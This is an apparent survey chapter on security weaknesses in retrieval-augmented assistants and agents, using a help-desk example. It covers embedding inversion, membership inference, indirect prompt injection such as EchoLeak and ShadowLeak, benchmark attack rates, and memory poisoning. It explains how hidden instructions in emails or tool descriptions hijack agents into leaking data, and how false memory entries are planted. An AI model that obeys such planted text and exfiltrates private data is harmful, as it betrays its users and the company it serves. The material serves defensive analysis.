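| Health-related prompts | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General prompts | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The general prompts, paraphrased | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health prompts were messages people had typed to a chatbot, not patient records, and many may follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which would make them easier to guess. The texts were also only about a dozen words long, while a passage in a RAG corpus often has a hundred or more. Exact recovery of a whole support email is therefore probably rarer than the table suggests.

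Other features of the test suggest a higher risk. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and a simple search, so an attacker who used more rounds or a more thorough search might recover more. The inexact reconstructions of prose were mostly close in meaning to the originals, so they could still leak information, but nobody measured how often they preserved names or account numbers, which a thief would care about most. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, and the trained attack can then be used on any stolen vectors from the same model.

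Attackers usually get the vectors by stealing a copy of the database, but the company that hosts it already has them. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) considers a host that runs every search correctly but tries to read its customers' queries from their embeddings. Standard inversion assumes that the attacker can use the embedding model or has many pairs of texts and vectors, but newer methods require less. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated vectors from an unknown model into another model's space without any matching pairs. The translated vectors contained enough information to classify the documents and infer some of their attributes. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reconstructs text using a correction model that doesn't have to be retrained for each new embedding model.

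Several defences alter the vectors before storage. The simplest multiplies every vector by the same secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that this fails because scaling changes a vector's length but not its direction, so an attacker can remove the scaling by dividing each vector by its length. Adding random noise changes the direction, but too much noise also spoils the search. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack on embeddings protected this way. A third option is encryption that still allows similarity search.

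The evidence for these defences depends on how well the attack used to test them works. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites an evaluation on medical text in which vec2text scored 0.009 out of 1 for overlap with the original, even though the vectors were unprotected. The off-the-shelf attack did not work on medical language, so a low score with the defence switched on did not show that the defence was effective.

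### Finding out whether a document is in the corpus

Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether the corpus contains a particular document. The attacker already has the document or knows what it says, and needs only query access. The result alone can be sensitive. For instance, someone with a copy of a confidential complaint could learn that the help desk has it on file.

Naseh, Peng and Suri (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether a system had a document by using about 30 ordinary-looking questions that it could answer only if it did, at a cost of less than $0.02 per document. Simple detectors flagged the strange prompts used in earlier attacks up to 76 times as often as these questions. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the new attack identified twice as many of the documents that were present as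 earlier attacks did.

A false-positive rate of 1% can still mislead an attacker who checks many documents without reason to suspect any of them is in the corpus. Suppose the attacker checks 1,000 documents, of which ten are in the corpus, and the attack finds five of them. It will also wrongly flag about ten of the 990 absent documents, so about two thirds of its positive results will be false. The attack is much more informative about a single document that the attacker already has reason to suspect is there.

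### Customers who share a database

A software company might sell the same help-desk assistant to 50 firms and keep all their documents in one vector database, with each firm as a tenant. A similarity search returns the nearest passages regardless of who owns them, so a missing tenant filter could put one firm's support emails into another firm's answers. This can happen without an attacker if a customer's question matches another firm's document.

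Filtering the results may not prevent every leak. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports a warning that attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents even when authentication works. The article gives no rate for such leaks, so their likelihood is much less certain than that of inversion.

Some designs separate groups by transforming embeddings differently for each access policy, so that only queries with the same transformation match. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) points out that an attacker who learns the transformation well enough can forge a query that the system accepts, without recovering an original embedding. A test of resistance to inversion would miss this attack.

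### OWASP's entry and the controls for this layer

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives these weaknesses an entry in its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* names five risks:

- unauthorised access to embeddings and the data behind them
- leaks between users of a shared database, along with conflicts between sources
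- embedding inversion
- data poisoning, whether deliberate or accidental
- unwanted changes in the model's behaviour, such as colder replies to a user in distress

The last of these is more a quality problem than an attack. The entry's scenarios are illustrations rather than reports of real incidents. OWASP (2026) published the 2026 edition of the list in August. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Invicti, the new edition moved the entry from eighth place to ninth and left its scope unchanged. Tampered embedding models fit better under the list's separate entry on supply chains, which covers third-party models and training data.

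The first of the four controls OWASP recommends in its 2025 entry is a database that enforces permissions and strictly partitions each group's data. For the help-desk vendor, a separate index for each firm would be safer than one index with a filter, because a forgotten filter exposes every firm's data, while a search of the wrong index is easier to prevent. The vendor could also check each user's permissions at query time. The second control is to validate documents and accept them only from verified sources, and the third is to review and label data when combining collections.

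The fourth is a log of retrievals that nobody can alter. It would help with some of the attacks above, since a document that suddenly appears in answers on unrelated subjects should be investigated. It would not help against inversion, because an attacker can run that on a stolen copy of the embeddings without querying the company's system.

None of the four deals directly with text written to be retrieved, which arrives through a permitted channel and gets an accurate embedding. A company can guard against direct writes by allowing only its own indexing software to write to the database, so that employees and customers can submit text but never choose its vector. It can guard against backdoors by installing embedding models only from publishers it trusts and checking that the files haven't changed.

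The 2025 entry lists inversion as a risk but doesn't mention encrypting vectors. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings the access controls and retention rules that suit the text they came from. For example, when a customer asks the help desk to delete an email, its embeddings should be deleted too, including those in backups.

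## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

A false wiki page can make the help-desk assistant give a wrong answer. A page or an email can also contain instructions to the assistant, and if the model follows them, the assistant does things that nobody at the company asked for. Indirect prompt injection, also known as agent hijacking, means placing instructions in content that a model will read, so that it follows them as if its user had given them. The instructions can be unrelated to the user's question, so an employee could ask about refunds, get an accurate reply and never learn that the assistant had also sent a customer's file to a stranger.

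### Origin

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of hiding instructions in retrieved text in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, most people thought of prompt injection as something a user typed into a chatbot to get round its rules or extract its hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once software adds web pages and emails to the prompt, a third party can supply the instructions. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running code from an unknown source.

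"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) tested indirect prompt injection on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on purpose-built applications that used GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page the user had open, including text that the page's author had made invisible. The paper also warned of worms, in which an email assistant reads a hostile message and sends copies to the user's contacts. These demonstrations were individual examples, so they showed that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

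In a plain chatbot, someone who injects an instruction mostly affects their own conversation. But NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* explains that an instruction stored in a shared database can reach any user whose question retrieves it.

### The four stages

For an injected instruction to do harm, an attacker has to place it, the system has to retrieve it, the model has to interpret it as an instruction, and the agent has to carry out the action. The chance of harm is the product of four chances, where the vertical bar means "given that":

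P(harm) = P(placed) × P(retrieved | placed) × P(followed | retrieved) × P(completed | followed)

Suppose someone wants the help-desk assistant to send them another customer's support thread. Placement is easy, because anyone can email the support address.

Retrieval is automatic if the assistant opens the email as new mail. An archived email is retrieved only if it ranks among the top k results for someone's question, which usually requires adding a string like those Chang and colleagues used.

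At the interpretation stage, the attack succeeds only if the model treats the customer's text as an instruction to follow. A blanket rule against following retrieved instructions would make the assistant much less useful, because some of them are legitimate. For example, the assistant is right to act on a wiki page that tells staff to open a ticket with the network team.

The last stage depends on the agent's tools, permissions and competence. The assistant must be able to find the other customer's thread and send it outside the company, with no rule or person stopping it. This stage can fail even after the model has accepted the instruction. In one test from 2024, the attacker tried to make an AI travel agent book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. The attack never fully succeeded, because the agent often did only one of the two.

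### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee one email.

The attack could expose anything in the model's context. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the researchers' own account, lists the chat history, material that Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, documents and Teams chats, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Access controls limited Copilot to what the employee was allowed to see, but that can include sensitive material (heise online, *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*).

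Security researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot. When the employee asked an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the hostile email along with internal documents. The email's instructions then made Copilot include confidential information in its answer, formatted so that the chat window automatically contacted an outside server. That request carried the information to the attacker. The attack got past a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed external links, and a restriction on which sites the window could contact.

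Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He describes EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind on a major AI application that needed no specific action by the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of data thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in about a dozen products. The two views are compatible, since earlier attacks typically relied on the user clicking a link or pointing the chatbot at hostile material.

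Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the inputs to both scores. Both raters judged that the attack worked over a network, was not complex, needed no privileges or user interaction, and had a high impact on confidentiality. Only Microsoft judged that the flaw also affected resources beyond the vulnerable component and had a small effect on integrity.

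Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies disclosed it publicly on 11 June. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded its exploitation status as "none" in June.

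EchoLeak has no known victims, but the evidence comes largely from Microsoft, which holds the server records that outsiders would need to check it. An affected employee would probably have noticed little, because the researchers could keep Copilot from citing the hostile email as a source. The EchoLeak fix did not rule out later leaks of the same general kind. In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the same product that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through command injection (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026).

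### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. EchoLeak had all three, and so does the help-desk assistant, which can read customers' threads, takes in email from strangers and sends replies.

Removing any one of these would block the theft, but a help desk needs all three to do its job. Without access to private data, the assistant could leak only public information to a hostile emailer. If it read only text written by trusted staff, an outsider could not give it instructions. Without a channel out, it might still gather another customer's details, but they would stay inside the company.

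The channel is the easiest of the three to overlook. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a reviewer who looked only for a "send" tool might have judged it safe, but the chat window provided a channel by loading outside content. A web search can also provide one, because the address an agent requests can contain data.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, ShadowLeak, in which researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a Gmail account and the web. They wrote an email with hidden instructions, invisible to a human reader, for the agent to find sensitive messages and send them out through a web request. Because the request came from the agent's servers, security software on the user's computer or company network might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025,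 after a report in June, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

Stealing data through an agent requires the combination of hostile text, private data, and a way to send that data out, but other harms require less. An agent that can delete tickets can do damage after reading one hostile email, even if it has no access to private data and can't send anything out.

### Tool descriptions and connectors

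Like documents and emails, tool descriptions can bring outside text into a prompt. The program typically adds a description of each tool to the prompt so the agent knows what the tool does. For a third-party tool, the publisher writes that description.

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. The program that offers the tools is an MCP server. Chu describes how a malicious server, which the agent cannot distinguish from a legitimate one, can extract sensitive data by hiding instructions in its tool descriptions. Suppose the help desk adds a parcel-tracking tool whose description contains an extra instruction about customer records. The description is in the prompt whatever the user asks, without being retrieved, so it could influence the model even in a session where the agent never tracks a parcel.

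Planting instructions in a tool's description is harder than planting them in an email, because someone at the company has to install the tool. However, an administrator may check what the tool does without considering that a model might obey the text of its description. Chu attributes every tool-layer attack in the survey to agents placing too much trust in text from the environment.

Connectors, which link an agent to accounts such as Gmail or a shared drive, also add entry points. They can complete the dangerous combination of private data, text from strangers, and a way to send data out. A mailbox alone provides all three if the agent has permission to send mail. A company that judges each connector separately as it adds them can miss the risk they create together.

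### AgentDojo

Researchers measure these attacks by giving an agent ordinary jobs in a simulated environment and placing hostile instructions in what its tools return. The most widely used test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024), which has 97 user tasks and 74 tools in four settings: an office workspace, Slack messaging, travel booking and online banking. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while one attacker goal is to make the agent send as much money as possible to another account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

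AgentDojo reports three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite the hostile text.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Ordinary program code scores each run, for example by checking whether money moved to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as judge because hostile text that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Their definition of utility under attack excludes harmful side effects, but *SecOPD* (2026) notes that in version 1.2.1 a single run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

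The test places the hostile text where the agent will find it, so the attack success rate reflects only how the agent interprets and acts on that text. With GPT-4o, the main attack succeeded in 46% to 48% of cases, depending on how much the attacker knew. The rate was 92% in the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned.

An average over such different settings depends on how many cases come from each. Version 1.2.1 has 949 cases, and all 320 additions are in the workspace setting, which grew from 38% to 59% of the total, so an agent's overall score could change even if its behavior did not.

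An attack success rate of zero can also be misleading, because the agent may have failed to act for other reasons. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports AgentDojo trials in which no attack succeeded under the default instructions. In those runs, the agent often held off on financial actions because it lacked details, which doesn't show that it recognised an attack. The researchers therefore also tested the agent with instructions to work more independently. Their strict count of successful attacks requires the attacker's goal to be completed with the right details, while their relaxed count also includes failed attempts, such as a payment with the wrong amount. The relaxed count is more informative about how the agent interpreted the injected text, since an agent that gets a detail wrong has already accepted the instruction.

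### AgentDyn

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo's tasks are too simple and predictable. By their count, only six of the 97 require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. AgentDojo also contains few legitimate instructions in outside text, so an agent can score well by ignoring every instruction it finds there. Their successor benchmark covers shopping, GitHub and daily life.

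| | AgentDojo (2024) | AgentDyn (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks | 97 | 60 |
| Test cases | 629 | 560 |
| Average tools available per task | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Average steps per task | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Average applications per task | 1.4 | 3.2 |

In AgentDyn, every task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. Li and colleagues also restrict where the attacker can write. In one AgentDojo task, the hostile text is in the body of an honest person's website, whereas AgentDyn puts it in an advertising banner, which an outsider could plausibly buy. Similarly, a customer of the help desk can write an email but cannot edit the refund policy.

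AgentDyn keeps AgentDojo's three scores. Without any added defence, some of the results were:

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 57.0% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 55.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
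| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 70.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 64.8% | 0.4% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had the same attack success rate, but Llama completed only a tenth of its tasks. An agent that fails at most tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too, so its low attack success rate is weak evidence of resistance. The same problem affects defences. Li and colleagues tested one that stopped every attack, but the agent using it completed none of its tasks.

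In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. In the table, however, the most capable models have some of the lowest attack success rates. That may be real progress, but Li and colleagues used a standard attack from AgentDojo and suspect that newer models have trained on it. They describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. A rate below 1% on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a newly written attack.

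Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask completed fewer tasks. A product that asks for confirmation might block some of these attacks, but it would interrupt its users.

### Repeated attempts

All these rates are for a single attempt, but an attacker who emails the help desk can try again the next day. If attempts were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.87% would give the attacker a 58% chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

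This figure is an upper limit for an attacker who repeats the same text. That is because the 0.87% is an average over many pairs of tasks and goals, and repetition may help little on some of them, as in CAISI's tests.

An attacker who changes the text between attempts can succeed more often. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings on GPT-4o and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. The success rate was about ten percentage points higher than with the best single wording, even though none of the four was tailored to the agent's earlier responses.

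People who adapt their attacks as they go are a harder test. Every model failed at least once in the contest that CAISI reported on. Participants also had to hide the hijacking from the user, as Dziemian explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (2026). Concealment matters because a user who notices the first successful attack can report it before the attacker tries again.

An attacker who plants an instruction in stored text can have it tried repeatedly without sending anything more. The assistant processes a new email once, but if the thread is archived, every later question that retrieves it gives the instruction another chance to work. These questions come from the company's own staff and customers.

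## False entries in an agent's memory

The notes a help desk assistant writes for itself may not record who supplied the information, whereas an archived email shows its sender. Suppose a stranger emails to say that a supplier's contact address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address in its notes. A month later an employee asks it to send the supplier a contract, and the contract goes to the stranger. The stranger didn't need to know when anyone would ask, and deleting the original email wouldn't remove the note.

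### How entries get in and come back

Long-term memory can hold facts about users and their work, records of past tasks, and procedures that the agent follows on similar tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) treats procedures as the most damaging target because they direct what the agent does. An agent may keep a separate memory for each user or one shared by all users, as when the help-desk assistant reuses notes from one customer's case to solve another's.

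An agent may save an entry to memory when it is asked to remember something, when it follows a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, or when it turns a finished task into a procedure. In each case the model decides what to save while reading text from many sources in one stream. Dash and colleagues found that typically nothing checks that decision before the entry is stored.

False entries can also enter memory through summaries. When a conversation outgrows the context window, a model condenses it, rarely with instructions to keep other people's claims separate from the user's. The summary can therefore present a claim from a customer's email as fact, and some agents then save the summary to long-term memory.

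Dash and colleagues tested attacks on this step against two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The hostile content reached memory in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes. Once stored, it influenced a related task in a later session 11% of the time on OpenClaw and 70% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 60% for Hermes.

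Hermes saves to memory more readily than OpenClaw and loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. OpenClaw was safer in these tests, though the two products also differ in other ways. For email and web tasks, the researchers pasted the hostile text into the prompt instead of having a tool fetch it.

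An ordinary injected instruction usually stops working when the conversation ends. David Kasabji of the company Conscia explains in O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that a planted memory can take effect weeks later in a conversation the attacker has no part in. By then the model treats it as part of the agent's existing knowledge.

### From database access to ordinary use

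The first well-known attack, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), assumed a powerful attacker who could add entries directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base and inspect the internals of the embedding model. The planted entries took effect only when a user's request contained a trigger phrase, so the attacker also needed a way to get that phrase into the request. Across agents for driving, question answering and health records, the agent retrieved the planted entries 82% of the time, although they made up less than 0.1% of all entries, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time.

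*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs much less access. It assumes the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory, and can't edit that memory or touch anyone else's requests. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to reason wrongly, for example by concluding that one patient's data is now filed under another patient's number. The agent saves this faulty reasoning as a past case and later uses it as an example when someone else asks about that patient.

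On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the false reasoning, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim led the agent to repeat it. This second rate ranged from 57% for attacks that made an agent mix up patients to 99% for attacks that steered a shopping agent to the wrong product. All the agents in the main test used GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

That test favoured the attacker, however. For most of the agents, Dong and colleagues mixed 15 attack queries with 50 ordinary ones, and none of the 50 mentioned the targeted patient or product. The agent therefore had few or no correct examples about the target, while a working hospital system would probably have plenty.

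### Memories that already hold honest entries

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, reran the patient mix-up with six legitimate entries already in memory, two of them about the victim. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o mini, and from 53% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. When the agent retrieved ten entries per question instead of three, the protection weakened and the rates rose to 38% and 27%, respectively. The experiment used a single pair of patients and older models, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the exact figures.

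The number of legitimate entries may matter less than their subject. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate in the patient test fell from 69% to 31%, but it stayed at 89% when the target was a medication and 98% in the shopping test. They suggest that questions about different patients look much alike, so the agent can retrieve legitimate records about other patients instead of the false ones.

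Chu's survey of papers up to April 2026 found no benchmark that measured attacks across sessions. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, have since built one from AgentDojo's tasks, and it is the most realistic test of memory systems so far. They appended hostile text to one tool result in the first session of a run, then let the agent continue with up to 59 more tasks without any further attack. Each agent used GPT-5.6-Luna and one of five existing memory systems.

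In the runs that mixed office work, travel, banking and messaging, the agents started either with an empty memory or with one that already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation:

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, empty at start | Later tasks affected, 50 earlier sessions | Runs affected at least once, empty at start | Runs affected at least once, 50 earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
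| A-MEM (linked notes) | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti (a graph of facts) | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora (facts linked to past sessions) | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The earlier conversations reduced the effect in all five systems but removed it in only one. The whole-run columns are more relevant to theft, because an attacker who wants one payment needs only one success. With Memora, the attack affected about one in 19 later tasks but succeeded at least once in nearly half the runs.

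Most of the reduction came from retrieval. In A-MEM, for example, the share of later tasks that retrieved the hostile content fell from 70% to 38%, while the agent acted on it about 12% of the time in both settings. Letta, by contrast, supplies a core block of notes in every session, and the hostile text often persisted there when the memory started empty. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing notes affected what Letta promoted to the core block, so the text rarely lasted.

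In the runs that started with an empty memory, four of the five systems also carried out the attacker's goal in 3% to 6% of unrelated tasks, such as a banking goal during a travel task. The test counts sessions and doesn't cover weeks of real time. Its 50 conversations about topics like documentaries also compete only mildly with the false entry. A memory full of genuine banking tasks might do more to crowd out a false payment instruction.

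Measured success rates are much higher when the test request is relevant to the planted entry. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent hostile emails and calendar invitations to five memory agents, each of which had already processed a simulated working week. They then made one request chosen to match the planted entry. Averaged over four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents stored the content 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The table's percentages, by contrast, cover every later task, including many for which the planted entry was irrelevant. An attacker who plants a false supplier address only cares about requests to write to that supplier, so the 60% figure is a better estimate of that attacker's success rate.

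### Companies planting recommendations

The best evidence from real use concerns marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that companies put on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses was a security vendor. Ready-made tools for building the buttons were freely available.

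These were attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the recommendation. It says that results varied between products and over time. Some behaviour others had reported no longer worked in its Copilot assistant. The finding does show that ordinary companies will try this when it takes little effort, and that they have a motive other than theft.

Researchers have also demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. These demonstrations provide little evidence of how often anyone attacks the products.

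### Controls on writing

Giving each user a separate memory would block MINJA's usual route, which requires the attacker and the victim to share one. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over the victim's account, but that is a much harder attack. With separate memories, the help-desk assistant could no longer learn from one customer's case how to solve another's. Separation also doesn't protect against hostile email addressed to the victim.

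An agent needs limits on what it may save to memory. Torres and colleagues built a filter in which a model scores each proposed entry on criteria such as its source, its potential for harm and whether it contradicts existing entries. Fixed rules then reject low-scoring entries, and a second model checks whether the first was itself manipulated. The strictest version let through an average of 15% of the hostile entries with three of the four models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. An existing filter that judged entries only on their usefulness let through 84%.

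The defence also screened entries at retrieval. With the strictest filter and the screen together, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama. On the memory system reported in most detail, the score for answering questions about the simulated week typically fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. The filter and the screen also add model calls, which take time and money. The attackers in this test didn't know about the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

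Other filters have blocked harmless content or let attacks through. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used the agent's own model to help score each entry's trustworthiness. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave perfect scores to all 82 entries it accepted, 54 of which were hostile. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag risky queries. In the patient test, it caught 123 of 135 attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries.

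A simpler principle is to store facts but not rules. The retrieval screen that Torres and colleagues tested partly follows it by dropping entries that contain instructions, unless they come from a trusted source. But a false address is stated as a fact, so it would pass a check that looked only for instructions. In the same study, a detector for injected instructions caught 85% of the hostile messages phrased as commands, but only 6% of those phrased as information or polite requests. The principle also excludes rules that users want an assistant to remember, such as always copying in the account manager.

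Recording where each entry came from would help with false facts, because the agent could decline to act on a new supplier address that came only from a stranger. Dash and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it, and Torres and colleagues tested it only in combination with their other checks. At a help desk, most useful information comes from customers, so a filter that distrusted all outsiders would discard a lot of it. The recorded source can also be wrong. The request behind a "Summarize with AI" button arrives as if the user had typed it, and a system that didn't distinguish pre-filled text from typed text would record the user as the source.

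### Expiry, review and rollback

Expiry means removing old entries or gradually reducing the trust placed in them. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues included a gradual decline in trust, but it removed nothing in either run. One run had no entries to remove, and in the other the hostile entries started with perfect scores. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker can plant an entry just before the victim asks. Expiry should still limit how long an undetected false entry does harm, but the agent will also forget legitimate facts that are still true.

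Users can also check an agent's memory themselves. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, lets people view saved memories, delete individual ones or turn the feature off. Manual review suits a personal assistant with a few dozen entries better than a shared help desk with thousands, and TechRadar notes that many users never look. According to the same article, the security company Forcepoint proposes interrupting users only for important changes. A new entry that contradicts an old one would wait for the user's confirmation, and payment details and security contacts would get extra scrutiny. The article reports no test of the proposal.

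Deleting a false entry may not be enough once the agent has acted on it, because the agent saves a record of what it did, and that record can repeat the false content. Yang and colleagues traced such records in runs where they had tuned the hostile text to each memory system. Depending on the system, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one entry that the agent had written or altered after the original attack, which deleting only the original would not have removed.

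Rollback removes the copies by restoring the whole memory to a point before the attack. This is simple if a clean backup exists, and Torres and colleagues did it before every attack scenario to keep their results separate. None of these studies measured rollback as a defence. A company that rolls back loses every legitimate entry saved since the backup. It also has to know when the false entry arrived, which it may not if the agent kept no record of sources and dates.

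## How errors spread through multi-step and multi-agent systems

An agent that acts on a false memory entry also saves a record of what it did, so one error can produce another. Errors can also spread within a single task, or between agents that pass work to each other. A cascading error is a mistake or manipulation at one step that later steps or other agents accept and build on. OWASP treats cascading failures as a separate risk category.

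### The compounding formula

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p however the others went, and a single error ruins the result. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then

P(success) = pⁿ

At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

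n = ln s / ln p

An agent with 95% accuracy per step can take about 14 steps before its chance of completing the whole task falls to 50%. At 99% accuracy it can take about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 690. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore make much longer tasks possible.

A check after each step has a similar effect. If the check catches a share c of the errors and the agent then corrects them, the formula becomes

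P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

If the check catches four out of five errors, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents working in parallel, with a central agent checking their output. It assumes that the workers' errors are independent and that the central agent detects a fixed share of them.

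Real agents don't fit these assumptions well. The formula is too pessimistic when an agent notices a mistake and fixes it, and too optimistic when an agent repeats a mistake because it is still in the agent's context.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues measured the second effect with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed common words, each with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best open model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

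Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. When the history was fully correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more often they got turn 100 wrong, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

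Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so the effect may matter less for the leading models of late 2026. However, the test scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its existing total, so a model could pass every later turn even if its total was still wrong from an early mistake. Similarly, a help-desk assistant that takes a wrong VPN address from the wiki can carry out every later step correctly and still send customers the wrong address.

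Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic tests. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures in GAIA (general assistant questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one WebShop run, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

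### Accidental and induced cascades

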